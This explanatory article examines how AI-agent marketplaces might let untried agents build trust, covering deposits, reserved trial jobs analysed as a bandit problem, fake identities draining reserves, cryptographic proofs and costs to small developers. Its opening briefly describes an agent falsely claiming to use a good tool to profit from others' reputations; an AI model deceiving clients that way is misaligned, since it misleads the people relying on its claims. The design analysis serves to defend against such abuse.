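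The financial position is supposed to make false claims expensive, but if an agent falsely claims to use a good tool, other agents' honest success with that tool may keep the position profitable. The liar's failures would also count against a tool it never used. According to the proposal, deposits alone probably won't stop determined attackers in valuable markets, and logs from secure hardware may be necessary. The proposal also has its own cold start problem, because the first tools have no reputations to pass on. Nobody has tested it, and it doesn't settle how to separate the effect of good tools from an agent's skill in using them.

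### Reserved work as a bandit problem

A marketplace could send a fixed share of ordinary jobs to untried agents. Choosing the size of that share is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. A player who always uses the best machine so far may never discover a better one, but trying an unknown machine risks a worse result.

Suppose an established audit agent has a 0.8 chance of finding the one serious flaw in a client's code. A new agent has a 30% chance of being excellent, with a success rate of 0.95, and a 70% chance of being weak, with a rate of 0.6. Its expected success rate is 0.705, so giving it the job as a trial lowers the chance of finding the flaw by 0.095. If missing the flaw would cost $10,000, the expected cost of the trial is $950.

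We assume for now that one carefully checked trial reveals which kind of agent the newcomer is. If it is excellent, every later job gains 0.15. The chance of this is 30%, so the trial is worth an average of $450 per later job.

| Later jobs of the same kind | Expected gain from the trial |
|---|---|
| 1 | −$500 |
| 3 | $400 |
| 10 | $3,550 |
| 100 | $44,050 |

The trial is worth running for a marketplace with a hundred more audits to place, but not for a client with only one. Pallais found the same gap between private cost and public benefit in hiring. The marketplace could close the gap here by paying the first client $950 from its commissions.

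In practice, a client learns less from one job. If it learns only that the newcomer found the flaw, the newcomer's expected success rate rises from 0.705 to 0.74, still below the established agent's 0.8. The newcomer needs three successes in a row to raise that estimate to 0.82. A useful reserve may therefore have to give each promising newcomer several jobs, or more detailed tests, instead of a single job.

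#### Fresh identities can drain the reserve

Standard solutions to the bandit problem favour untried options because trying them yields the most information. These solutions usually assume that the set of options is fixed. In an open market, an attacker can add new ones for free, and each gets the full preference given to anything untried.

Suppose ten real newcomers compete for reserved jobs with 990 identities that belong to one company and find the flaw only 20% of the time. If the marketplace chooses at random, the company gets 99% of the reserved jobs. An average trial now costs about $5,950 and brings an expected gain of only $4.50 on each later job, so it would take more than 1,300 later jobs to recover the cost.

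The marketplace could limit each verified principal to one place in the queue, or require a demonstration task before an agent can enter it. AgentValve's TrustRoots also have limited budgets for newcomers, and its fee makes draining them expensive. But the fee protects newcomers' access less well than clients' money, because an attacker willing to burn $1,000 could use up a $1,000 budget and keep real newcomers out until the TrustRoot renewed it.

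### Proving facts that need no history

Some useful facts about a new agent don't depend on its track record, so a client could consider them before anyone has hired it. For example, the security company might prove that it has liability insurance or enough money to pay a large claim, and cryptography might let it do so without publishing its accounts.

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a research centre announced on 9 November 2026, aims to build tools that would let new agents back their claims with independent evidence. Its *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier. An unfamiliar supplier's agent says that its company meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable, but the records that support these claims are confidential. CCTI wants to tie such records to their sources,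 then combine them into proofs that don't reveal the underlying data.

CCTI's central claim, which it calls a hypothesis, is that agents with cryptographic proofs can reach agreements that people, or agents without such proofs, would not. The centre is still developing the infrastructure needed to test this. It has a £2.4 million grant from the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In its *Scaling Trust call for proposals*, ARIA planned to fund three research centres alongside smaller projects.

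As with other cryptographic evidence, a proof can be valid even if the record behind it is wrong. CCTI is meant to avoid trusted intermediaries, but a client would still have to trust the bank, meter or inspector that produced the original data. Proof that the security company is solvent helps the client judge whether the company could pay compensation, but is of little help in judging whether its agent will find the flaws.

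### Who can afford to be new

Every route favours some newcomers over others for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Deposits and entry fees favour operators who can raise money cheaply. Inherited reputation favours large operators, because a company with twenty successful agents can launch another with a good starting score, while a lone developer's first agent has no reputation to inherit.

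Benchmarks favor large operators even though everyone takes the same test, because large operators can spread the cost over more jobs. A $1,000 test adds ten cents per job for a company whose agent does 10,000 jobs, but $50 per job for a developer whose agent does twenty. Requiring proof of insurance or financial strength creates a similar bias, since a small developer may have neither.

A marketplace can reduce these differences by paying for the tests itself. A 1% levy on a hundred $800 audits would raise $800, enough for four demonstration tasks at $200 each. Agents that passed could enter the draw for reserved jobs. Established agents and their clients would bear most of the cost, but clients would also gain from finding better agents. The marketplace would still need to check who controls each applicant, or one company could use up the free tests by applying under different names.

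Deposits could also scale with the size of the job, so that a newcomer doesn't have to put down an $800 audit's deposit to accept a $10 one. A marketplace could limit inherited reputation by counting the record of an operator's other agents as no more than a few jobs. A large operator's new agent would still find its first clients more easily, but a developer's only agent could overtake it after a modest number of independently checked successes.
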